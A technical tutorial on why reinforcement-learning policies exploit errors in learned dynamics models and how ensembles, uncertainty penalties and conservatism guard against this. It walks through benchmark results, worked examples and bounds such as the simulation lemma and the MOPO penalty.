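# Guarding against errors in learned models in reinforcement learning: ensembles, robust objectives and the cost of too much caution

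## Why policies exploit errors in learned models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to collect as much reward as possible. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. For a simulated robot learning to walk, the state lists its joint angles and velocities, the action is a set of motor torques, and the reward grows with the distance the robot covers in that step.

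The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Most algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as an effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and what the robot does a thousand steps from now hardly matters. The value of a policy is its expected return. Many algorithms also estimate Q-values. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. These algorithms update each Q-value using the estimated Q-value of the next state, which is called bootstrapping, so an error in one estimate spreads to others.

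A dynamics model is a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. Training one is ordinary supervised learning. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) fitted neural networks to recorded transitions by minimising the squared error of the predicted next state. The agent can then practise on simulated sequences of states, actions and rewards (rollouts), which need only computing time. On simulated walking and swimming robots, Kurutach and colleagues' method matched the best model-free algorithms, which learn from real experience alone, with about a hundredth of the real data.

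A wrong model does less harm when the agent can test its predictions. In online learning, the agent keeps acting in the real environment. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot can keep running while leaning forward at 60 degrees, the robot tries it and falls over, and the fall becomes training data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't correct the model this way, because it must learn a policy from a fixed dataset, collected by one or more earlier behaviour policies, without any further contact with the environment. People use offline learning where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, as in industrial control or medicine.

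### A game without fireballs

The best-known example of a policy exploiting model errors comes from *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained a model to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the learned game. The controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent could move in a way that extinguished it, neither of which is possible in the real game.

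With the model at its least random setting, the agent survived 2,086 steps in the learned game and 193 in the real one. A policy that chose actions at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the training gave the agent no advantage there.

Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in the learned model by using the model's errors, but scores badly in the real environment. When the environment is itself a learned model, "the agent optimizes against the quirks of a neural network" (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

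Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions noisier so that the agent could not reliably exploit the model's errors. At a moderately high noise setting, the agent survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more noise, the real score fell to 753, so too much caution can hurt performance as well as too little.

### Why the best-looking policy is an overrated one

A search for the highest predicted return favours bugs like the one with the fireballs, even when the model has no general tendency to overestimate returns. The agent's discovery of that bug was therefore not just bad luck.

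Suppose ten walking policies all have a true return of 100, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will average about 115. With a thousand such policies, the highest estimate averages about 132, though that policy's true return is still 100. Policy optimisation in effect compares far more than a thousand candidates. Statisticians and economists call this effect the winner's curse, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the related name "optimizer's curse" to work by Smith and Winkler in 2006.

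A more accurate model helps less than one would hope. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment rule could beat a random one. A standard method, which fits a model of employment outcomes and uses it both to optimise and to evaluate the assignments, still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also proves that large false gains remain possible when the model is accurate on held-out data and well calibrated, and even when separate halves of the data are used to choose the policy and to judge it. Part of the explanation is regularisation, a standard technique that pulls a model's predictions towards a default where data are thin. The resulting bias is small on the historical data but can become large on the cases that a new policy produces.

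These are one-shot decisions. In sequential problems, the policy's actions also affect which states come next, which makes the problem worse. Kurutach and colleagues observed that optimisation steers the policy towards regions where data are scarce and the model is inaccurate. Cross-validation, the usual check against overfitting, cannot detect this because it measures accuracy on states drawn from the same distribution as the data. Testing the policy from new starting states in the same model was not enough either, because the model repeats its errors there.

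If the walking robot's dataset contains only upright gaits, a network trained on it will still output a prediction for a steep tilt, but that prediction will be more or less arbitrary. The network will predict that the robot collapses from some tilted postures when a real one would recover, and that it glides forward on one knee at high speed from others. Optimisation steers the policy away from the first kind of posture and keeps refining the knee glide.

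### How small errors accumulate

A rollout feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. If each prediction has a 1% chance of putting the robot in a wrong state, the chance of at least one wrong step is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% over 5 steps and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% over 100. The real effect may be milder, since some wrong steps are harmless, or more severe, since a wrong state is likely to be an unfamiliar one where the next prediction is even less accurate.

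The simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh, turns this into a statement about returns. In words: if a model's predictions are close to the truth in every state and for every action, then the value that any fixed policy has in the model is close to its true value, but the permitted gap grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon. For the formula, let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward and δ the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, that is, the most by which they can differ in the probability they give to any event. Then the true value V and the model's value V̂ satisfy

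$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound is very loose at long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the probability at each step, and after enough steps it has misplaced more than there is. They tracked instead the overlap between the true and predicted state distributions, which after t steps is at least (1−δ)ᵗ, the same arithmetic as in the 1% example. This gives

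$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

and no smaller bound can hold in general, because they exhibit a two-state example that reaches it. With perfectly predicted rewards and δ = 0.01 the two formulas compare as follows.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
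| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

So a model that is wrong 1% of the time may misjudge a policy's value over 100 steps by half the maximum total reward. A policy optimised in the model may fall short of the best policy by up to twice that error, because the model may undervalue the best policy by the full bound and overvalue the selected policy by the same amount.

δ is the *largest* error over all states and actions, including those absent from the dataset, and this matters more than the constants. Validation error is an average over states that the behaviour policy visited, so a low value does not limit δ, and in offline learning nothing else does either.

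### Almost every imperfect model misranks some policies

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's estimated value. Choosing between policies requires less accuracy, because the model only has to rank them correctly. For example, a model that undervalued every gait by 20% could still be used to pick the fastest.

This weaker requirement almost always fails too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if some policy π has a higher value than another policy π′ in the model but a lower value in reality. The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes at least one policy along with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless either the learned or the real environment gives all policies the same value, or the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does.

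The argument is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the model's value and the true value each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ, some small step raises one value and lowers the other, so the model misranks the policies at the two ends of that step. Misranking can be avoided only if the two directions coincide everywhere. Because both values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement in one small region forces agreement on the whole ranking.

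The theorem also holds for the set of near-optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, so restricting attention to sensible policies doesn't help.

The theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that the mistake is large. The two policies' true returns may differ by only a thousandth of a point. Among near-optimal policies the loss in true return is small, because policies within some margin of the best true return cannot differ from each other by more than that margin. The paper acknowledges this limitation and offers a graded version, in which a model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the predicted return is more than ε higher for one while the true return is more than ε higher for the other. If rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than the "safe horizon".

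$$H=\tfrac12\Big(1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}+(1-\varepsilon)^2}\,\Big).$$

If δ = 0.01 and the tolerance ε is 1, the most reward that a single step can bring, then 1 + ε is 2, the square root is √(400 + 0) = 20, and H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. This agrees with the tight simulation lemma, by which the largest possible misjudgement at a horizon of 11 is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, exactly the tolerance. Walking robots normally train with γ near 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps. To get the same guarantee at that horizon, which is roughly ten times longer, δ would have to be about a hundred times smaller, or 0.0001.

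This formula is unsuitable for setting a discount factor. Beyond the safe horizon, a large misranking is possible but may not occur for a given model. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions, which rules out a robot with continuous joint angles. Total variation distance causes a further problem. If the true next state is a single point and the model predicts a slightly different point, the distance between them is already 1, the maximum, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 shrinks to two steps. The general relationship still applies in practice, in that a longer safe horizon requires a much more accurate model. H limits how far ahead the *objective* looks, and the length of model rollouts is a separate choice.

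### The opposite failure

Conservatism, or pessimism, is meant to counter optimisation's drift towards behaviour that the data do not support. It deliberately lowers the estimated value of such behaviour, for instance by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty or by judging each policy under the worst plausible model. Over-conservatism is conservatism strong enough to make the agent reject behaviour that would do better. For example, a robot whose dataset contains only a slow shuffle may keep shuffling, although a longer stride would have worked.

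*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to a slot machine with two arms. Arm 0 pays out half the time, and the dataset consists entirely of pulls of arm 0. Several reward models were trained on this dataset. Their predictions differed about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0, as they should, since the dataset contains no pulls of arm 1. But once the penalty on disagreement between the models is large enough, the agent always pulls arm 0, whether arm 1 always pays out or never does.

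No analysis of that dataset could show whether the caution was right, because the records would look the same if arm 1 gave a reward 10% of the time or 90%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data rather than randomness in the environment, and only new data would reduce it.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proved a general result for slot machines with any number of arms. For every algorithm that performs optimally in some environment, there is another environment in which it does arbitrarily worse than the best strategy there. In the worst case, a pessimistic rule, an optimistic rule and one that simply trusts the averages are about equally good. Which rule does best depends on which arms the dataset covers. Pessimism does best if at least one good arm is well sampled, and optimism does best in the rarer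 case where the bad arms are well sampled and the good ones are not. If chance decides which arms are well sampled, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee with probability at least 1 − 1/k for k arms, so at least 99% with a hundred arms. This is a decent reason to lean towards caution by default, though it doesn't establish how cautious to be.

Deployment exposes exploitation more readily than excessive caution. The agent that survived 2,086 steps in the learned model survived only 193 in the real environment, a gap that is hard to miss. An over-cautious policy performs at least about as well as estimated, and the logs contain no data on a better stride that it never tried.

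### D4RL and NeoRL

Although the policy learns only from a fixed dataset, researchers can measure both failures by testing it in the simulator that produced the data. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard collection of datasets, which typically contain a million steps each. In its most used tasks, one of three simulated bodies must move forward: the one-legged Hopper, or the two-legged HalfCheetah or Walker2d. Each task has several datasets. "Random" comes from an untrained policy and "medium" from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything recorded while training to that level, and "medium-expert" combines equal amounts of medium and expert data. Harder tasks include AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal in a maze, and Adroit, which uses a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

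Results appear as normalised scores:

$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 6,000 gives a score of 50.6. The expert on these three bodies is itself a trained agent, and scores above 100 are possible.

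Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) argued in *NeoRL* that D4RL's data come from unusually exploratory policies, whereas operators of real plants stick to what they know. Their benchmark uses narrower data from policies at about 25%, 50% and 75% of expert return ("low", "medium" and "high"), in sets of 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories. Many of the offline algorithms they tested did not clearly beat the policy that collected the data when that policy ran without its added noise. Choosing among trained policies by offline evaluation was hardly better than choosing at random. Later work usually reports NeoRL results on the same three simulated bodies as D4RL. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026), for example, does so with 1,000 trajectories each and the same normalised score. A 2025 successor, NeoRL2, has tasks modelled on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare.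 *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes these as tasks in which actions take effect only after a delay and the datasets are small.

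## Training an ensemble and testing whether its disagreement predicts error

The most common guard against exploitation begins with training several dynamics models, the members of an ensemble, on the same data. Where the dataset holds many transitions, every member has to fit them, so their predictions are nearly the same. Where it holds none, training does not constrain their predictions, and each member extrapolates differently. One member may predict that the walking robot glides on its knee while the other four predict that it falls over. Whether the members actually disagree where they are wrong has to be tested, and the answer varies a good deal between tasks.

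### Building the members

A member is usually a network that outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each component of the next state. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combined such networks into an ensemble in a method called PETS. If the true next value of a component is y, the training loss for that component is

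$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\sigma^2 .$$

A smaller σ² increases the penalty for errors because the first term divides by σ², while a larger σ² increases the second term. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error. If the network's predictions of walking speed typically miss by 0.2 metres per second on some kind of ground, it learns σ = 0.2 there.

The predicted variance, σ², is meant to represent randomness in the environment, or aleatoric uncertainty. The loss constrains it only at the training points, and Chua and colleagues saw it collapse towards zero or explode on unfamiliar states, a weakness they describe as under-appreciated. They therefore kept it between the lowest and highest values it takes on the training data. This protects the rollouts, but it also means that a bizarre posture can't get a higher predicted variance than the noisiest familiar one.

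The members also have to differ from each other. In ME-TRPO, the method of Kurutach and colleagues, they differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training data. PETS also trains each member on its own resampled dataset, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N available. Each resampled dataset contains about 63% of the distinct transitions, so each member misses a different part of the data.

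Chua and colleagues found that five members were enough in all their experiments. They also compared four kinds of model on four simulated control tasks. Ensembles of networks that output a variance generally did best, followed by single networks with a variance output, ensembles without one, and single networks without one. The variance output therefore helped at least as much as having several members, although these experiments were in online learning.

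Many later methods take a selection step from MBPO, a 2019 method described below. They train seven members and generate rollouts only with the five that have the lowest validation error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that others had adopted these numbers but nobody had justified them. The selection also does little to remove members whose exploitable errors lie away from the data. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, instead train a larger pool and draw a new ensemble from it at every iteration of policy training.

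### Drawing a member for each step or each rollout

At each step of a rollout, the ensemble predicts several candidate next states, but the rollout needs only one. Kurutach and colleagues compared ways of choosing it, using five members. Picking a random member at every step was the most robust method across environments. Using the mean or median prediction did not prevent overfitting, and on HalfCheetah the policy got worse late in training. Using one member for an entire rollout also meant the policy could exploit individual members.

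Suppose one member in five permits the knee glide. If each rollout uses a single member, the robot glides to the end in a fifth of its rollouts, and the enormous return from those may outweigh the falls in the rest. If each step uses a randomly drawn member, the chance of drawing the faulty one ten times in a row is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The glide almost always ends after a step or two, so the policy gains little by attempting it.

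Keeping the same member throughout a rollout can also make sense. The laws of physics do not change from one step to the next, so a rollout inside a single member follows one consistent hypothesis about the world. This also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Variation among rollouts from the same member reflects randomness, while variation between the members' averages reflects missing data. Chua and colleagues tried both schemes and found that the choice mattered much less than the type of network. This is probably because PETS plans its actions instead of training a policy. It searches for a promising sequence of actions from the robot's actual state, executes only the first action and then searches again, so it has less time to exploit a modelling error.

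Kurutach and colleagues also used the ensemble to decide when to stop training the policy. After every five policy updates, they ran the policy in each member separately and continued as long as it had improved in more than 70% of them, or at least four out of five. They then compared ensembles of 1, 5, 10 and 20 members. Performance kept improving as they added members, most clearly on the harder HalfCheetah and Ant tasks. With a single model on the Swimmer task, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

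### The MBPO loop

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), whose training loop most later methods reuse. From PETS, MBPO takes an ensemble of models that are trained on resampled data and output variances. From ME-TRPO, it takes the practice of picking a random ensemble member at each step. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a model-free algorithm that learns Q-values alongside a policy and rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random.

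1. Train the ensemble to predict next states and rewards from all the real transitions so far.
2. Take an action in the real environment and add the result to the real dataset.
3. Pick many states at random from the real dataset. From each, run the current policy in the ensemble for k steps, drawing a new member at every step, and store the simulated transitions in a separate buffer.
4. Update the Q-values and the policy on batches from that buffer.
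5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and retrain the ensemble at regular intervals.

Because rollouts start from real states rather than from the beginning of an episode, k can be small even when the task lasts a thousand steps. The model generates enough data for MBPO to make 20 to 40 policy updates per real step, more than usually works for model-free algorithms. On the Ant task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic alone did after 3 million. The loop is still standard teaching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the practical response to model error and suggests mixing in real transitions, with roughly 5 to 20 simulated transitions for each real one once the model is good enough.

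An offline method can't carry out step 2. It trains the ensemble once on the fixed dataset and then repeats steps 3 and 4, without the correction from real experience that MBPO relied on.

MBPO and ME-TRPO use the ensemble only to vary the environment in which the policy trains, so the policy has to work under several models to earn a high return. Nothing in the loop computes how far the members disagree. Offline methods usually also use the spread of the predictions as an estimate of the model's error. Varying the environment can help even if that estimate is poor, but a penalty on uncertainty can't, because it removes reward wherever the estimate is high, even where the model is accurate.

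### Three measures of uncertainty

For a given state and action, let member i of N predict the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and let μ̄ be the average of the means. Three measures are in common use.

- **Maximum predicted variance** is the largest spread that any single member predicts, maxᵢ ‖σᵢ‖. Some papers write it with the variance and others with its square root.
- **Largest pairwise difference** is the greatest distance between two members' means, maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖.
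- **Ensemble standard deviation** treats the members as one mixed distribution and takes its standard deviation:

$$u=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2\right)-\bar\mu^2}.$$

The quantity under the root equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, so it combines randomness with disagreement. The maximum predicted variance does not measure disagreement, because it never compares one member with another.

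The following invented predictions are for the robot's speed at the next step, in metres per second, from an ensemble of three.

| Situation | Means | Each member's σ | Maximum predicted σ | Largest pairwise difference | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright gait, plenty of data | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Loose gravel, plenty of data | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
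| Steep tilt, no data | 0.5, 2.0, 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| Knee glide, no data, true speed 0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.13 |

For the steep tilt, the means lie 1.5, 0 and 1.5 from their average, so their variance is (2.25 + 0 + 2.25)/3 = 1.5. Adding the average predicted variance of 0.01 and taking the square root gives 1.23.

The members have learned the gravel well, and the high values there reflect its randomness. A penalty based on either of the two measures that are high on gravel would discourage the robot from walking there, although there is nothing left to learn. The maximum predicted variance does not detect the problem with the steep tilt at all. The knee glide looks as safe as the ordinary gait on all three measures, even though every member is wrong by about 3 metres per second.

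The gravel problem does not arise on the D4RL robots because their simulated physics is deterministic. The predicted variance there can only reflect how badly a network fits the data, so it is a more sensible measure of model error than its name suggests.

### How well the measures track real errors

Lu and colleagues compared the measures on HalfCheetah and Hopper under two protocols. In one, the transfer test, they trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and had it predict transitions from the same robot's other datasets, collected by different policies. This tests whether a measure can identify errors on unfamiliar data.

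The second protocol examines errors that policies learn to exploit. The researchers trained policies inside the model with no penalty for uncertainty, then kept the five whose returns the model overestimated the most. They recorded rollouts of these policies in the model, loaded each state and action into the real simulator, and compared the true next state with the predicted one. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the squared prediction error, averaged over datasets. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions perfectly by error, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

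| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploited | Hopper, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One member's divergence from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

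The last two rows show measures, taken from other methods, that compare the members' whole predicted distributions. They mostly fail to predict error, probably because they are sensitive to small errors in the predicted variances. The three common measures perform similarly, with the ensemble standard deviation slightly ahead.

The fall in correlation on HalfCheetah, from about 0.8 to about 0.6, matters more than the differences between measures. If error and uncertainty were normally distributed, the more uncertain of two random predictions would have the larger error 81% of the time at a correlation of 0.82, and 72% of the time at 0.61. The correlation does not fall in this way on Hopper. The policies in this test were trained without a penalty. Training with one favours errors on which the ensemble members agree, so the correlation along those policies' rollouts may well be lower.

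Large errors along a rollout tend to come in short spikes, after which the model may return to accurate predictions. Lu and colleagues therefore tested whether the measures could identify the worst 10% of steps. They scored each measure by the probability that it is higher for a randomly chosen bad step than for a randomly chosen ordinary one. The ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 when the worst steps were those with the largest errors, and 0.79 when they were those furthest from any state and action in the dataset. For the worst 1%, the scores were 0.93 and 0.90. Average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.25 for the 1% of steps with the largest errors, so even a measure with a high score raises many false alarms when bad steps are rare.

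So disagreement detects prediction errors better than it detects distance from the data. In one Hopper rollout, the model was accurate at some points far from its training data and wrong at others close to it. This is an advantage over methods that keep the policy near the dataset, because a robot may use a longer stride that no one recorded if the ensemble members agree in their predictions of it. But the guard then relies on agreement being a sign of accuracy.

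A measure that takes the maximum across members tends to grow with ensemble size, because more members bring more extreme values, so a penalty tuned for seven members may be much too strong for fifteen. The ensemble standard deviation hardly changes with size. Lu and colleagues found that no ensemble size was best across datasets, and that adding members sometimes improved the ranking of errors while weakening the linear relation to their size. Lin and colleagues describe the standard deviation of ensemble predictions as the usual measure in current offline methods.

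### Right order, wrong size

Rank correlation ignores scale, so an estimate that is always a tenth of the true error still scores 1. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both ranking and scale on a released dynamics model of a four-legged robot, whose developers subtract ensemble disagreement from the reward. Over 100-step rollouts, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90. But only 4.6% of the true values lay within one estimated standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

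Part of the discrepancy arose because the code averages the five predictions at each step and feeds the average to every member as the next input. Since the members always restart from the same state, their differences don't accumulate as the errors do. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The spread was too small even at a single step, and the five members share most of their network, which limits how far they can differ.

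A larger penalty weight could make up for a constant shortfall, but a shortfall that grows along the rollout is harder to fix, because a single weight will penalize either early steps too much or late ones too little. But Singh trained no policies and used only one robot with one gait, so how much this reduces performance is unknown.

The same test revealed a defect in the members' predicted variances. The code trains each member on the squared error of a sampled prediction instead of the loss given earlier. The expected value of that squared error is (y−μ)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 however noisy the data are, so the predicted variance shrinks towards zero during training. The developers' penalty does not use this variance, but a penalty based on the maximum predicted variance would nearly vanish.

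### When all the members make the same mistake

The knee glide in the table of invented predictions is a case that no measure of disagreement can catch. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal account of it for ensembles of models that score other models' answers, and the algebra carries over to dynamics models. Write the error of member j as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and the uⱼ are independent. If both have mean zero, then

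$$\text{expected squared error of the average}=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

The error c that all members share does not appear in their disagreement. Adding members reduces the other part of the error but does not reduce Var(c), so the members of a large ensemble can agree closely and still be badly wrong.

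The dynamics models in an ensemble can share errors for several reasons. They train on the same dataset, and a posture missing from it is also missing from every resample. They usually also have the same architecture and loss, so they may extrapolate in similar ways. Lu and colleagues mention another cause, feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to nearly the same internal representation. If every member maps an unfamiliar posture to nearly the same representation as a familiar one, they will all treat the two alike.

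For models that work from camera images, whether disagreement predicts error can depend on the data. In a common design, a pretrained network with fixed weights turns each image into a list of features, and the dynamics model predicts the next features. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports tests of five such models built on the same image network. Disagreement ranked their errors reasonably well on data from policies performing the task, with a correlation of 0.678, but the correlation fell to 0.027 on data from random actions, with an interval that included zero.

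In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured physical error as the distance between the predicted and true position of a block that a simulated arm pushes across a table. For one-step predictions under familiar conditions, disagreement among three models had a rank correlation of 0.56 with this error. The correlation fell almost to zero over rollouts of up to 50 steps. Making the surface slippery raised the error to 2.8 times its normal level but lowered disagreement by about a quarter. Changing the lighting, which does not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

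Khan and Šiljak traced this to the information the models used. The input gives the arm's speed, but the block's motion has to be inferred from the images. The models made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which is the only clue that a surface is slippery, so there was no reason for their predictions to differ on one. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not help and that the architecture has to change. Their ensemble members were trained for only about 5% of the original model's optimisation steps, but the fully trained original also made little use of the block's earlier responses.

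Khan and Šiljak also summarise a finding by Berger and colleagues that long rollouts in recurrent image-based models drift back towards regions that the data cover well. The ensemble members agree there, so disagreement shrinks while the rollout moves further from what would really happen. If those regions also have high rewards, the model overestimates the return, and a penalty on disagreement does not prevent this.

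### Alternatives to ensembles

A Gaussian process is a statistical method that computes uncertainty from how similar a new input is to the training data, and it does not produce arbitrary variances. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed PETS on the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the researchers could not run it on the harder tasks.

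One can also measure an input's distance from the training data directly. This catches some unfamiliar inputs on which an ensemble agrees, but in an image-based model it can miss a slippery floor, which looks like any other floor. Combining the two signals may work better than either. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports that an equal-weight mix of disagreement and a score for closeness to the data ranked errors better than disagreement alone. The gap between a prediction and what the robot then observes is more reliable still, and it doubled on Khan and Šiljak's slippery surface. But it can be measured only after the robot has acted, so it can be used to stop a deployed robot, not to score a simulated rollout.

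The most direct challenge to ensembles comes from Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. An autoregressive model predicts the components of the next state one at a time, using each prediction as an input for later ones. It can therefore learn that a knee angle and a foot position vary together, whereas an ordinary network with a variance output treats their errors as independent. The researchers used the model's predicted standard deviation as the penalty and compared the resulting Hopper policies with those from an ensemble.

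| Hopper dataset | Autoregressive model | Single ordinary network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.3 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 67.0 | 33.1 | 14.1 |
| Medium-replay | 70.6 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 | not run | 32.1 |

These scores are normalised, and about 30 corresponds to a Hopper that only stands up. The autoregressive model's uncertainty was much better calibrated one step ahead than that of the ensemble, which overstated its errors. Benechehab and colleagues explain that each member's variance was already about right, and that the ensemble standard deviation also includes the variance of the means. Singh's ensemble understated its errors, but its uncertainty estimate was only the spread of the means, and its members shared most of their network.

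Over ten steps, the autoregressive model was often less accurate than the ensemble. On the random dataset, it explained 50% of the variation in the true states, while the ensemble explained 94%. The autoregressive model's policies still did well, and Benechehab and colleagues suggest this is because an algorithm that learns Q-values from single transitions depends mainly on one-step errors.

The comparison covers one robot, with three training runs per entry. The scores come from the best policy seen during training, which the researchers identified by testing in the real simulator. The ensemble also did unusually badly. After tuning, Lu and colleagues' ensembles scored 69 on an earlier version of the medium dataset and 91 on medium-replay, so poorly chosen settings may explain much of the gap in the table.

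## Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can guard against exploitation by making doubtful behaviour less rewarding. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, run the MBPO loop offline but replace each predicted reward r with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u(s, a) is the estimated uncertainty for that state and action, and the penalty weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of it. If the penalty always covers the effect of the model's errors, a policy's return in the penalised model is never higher than its real return. However hard the optimiser searches, the policy it finds will then do at least as well in reality as in the penalised model.

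### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

Suppose the robot spends the first j steps of an episode in the learned model and the rest in the real environment. With j = 0, it earns the policy's real return, J(π). As j grows, its return approaches Ĵ(π), the return in the model. Raising j by one changes a single transition, whose next state now comes from the model instead of from reality. Everything after that transition happens in the real environment either way, so the return changes only if the two next states differ in their true value V:

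$$G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\text{model}}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\text{real}}[V(s')].$$

Adding up the changes for every j gives the model's error about the policy's return:

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\gamma\;\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This equation is exact, and the average on the right is over rollouts in the model. The simulation lemma uses the largest error anywhere for every step, but this equation counts only the errors along those rollouts. A wrong prediction about steep tilts therefore doesn't matter if the policy stays upright in the model.

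Nobody can compute G without knowing the real environment, but it has an upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no two states can differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so |G| is at most 1/(1−γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states. If u is at least as large as that distance wherever the policy goes, then setting λ = γ/(1−γ) gives

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

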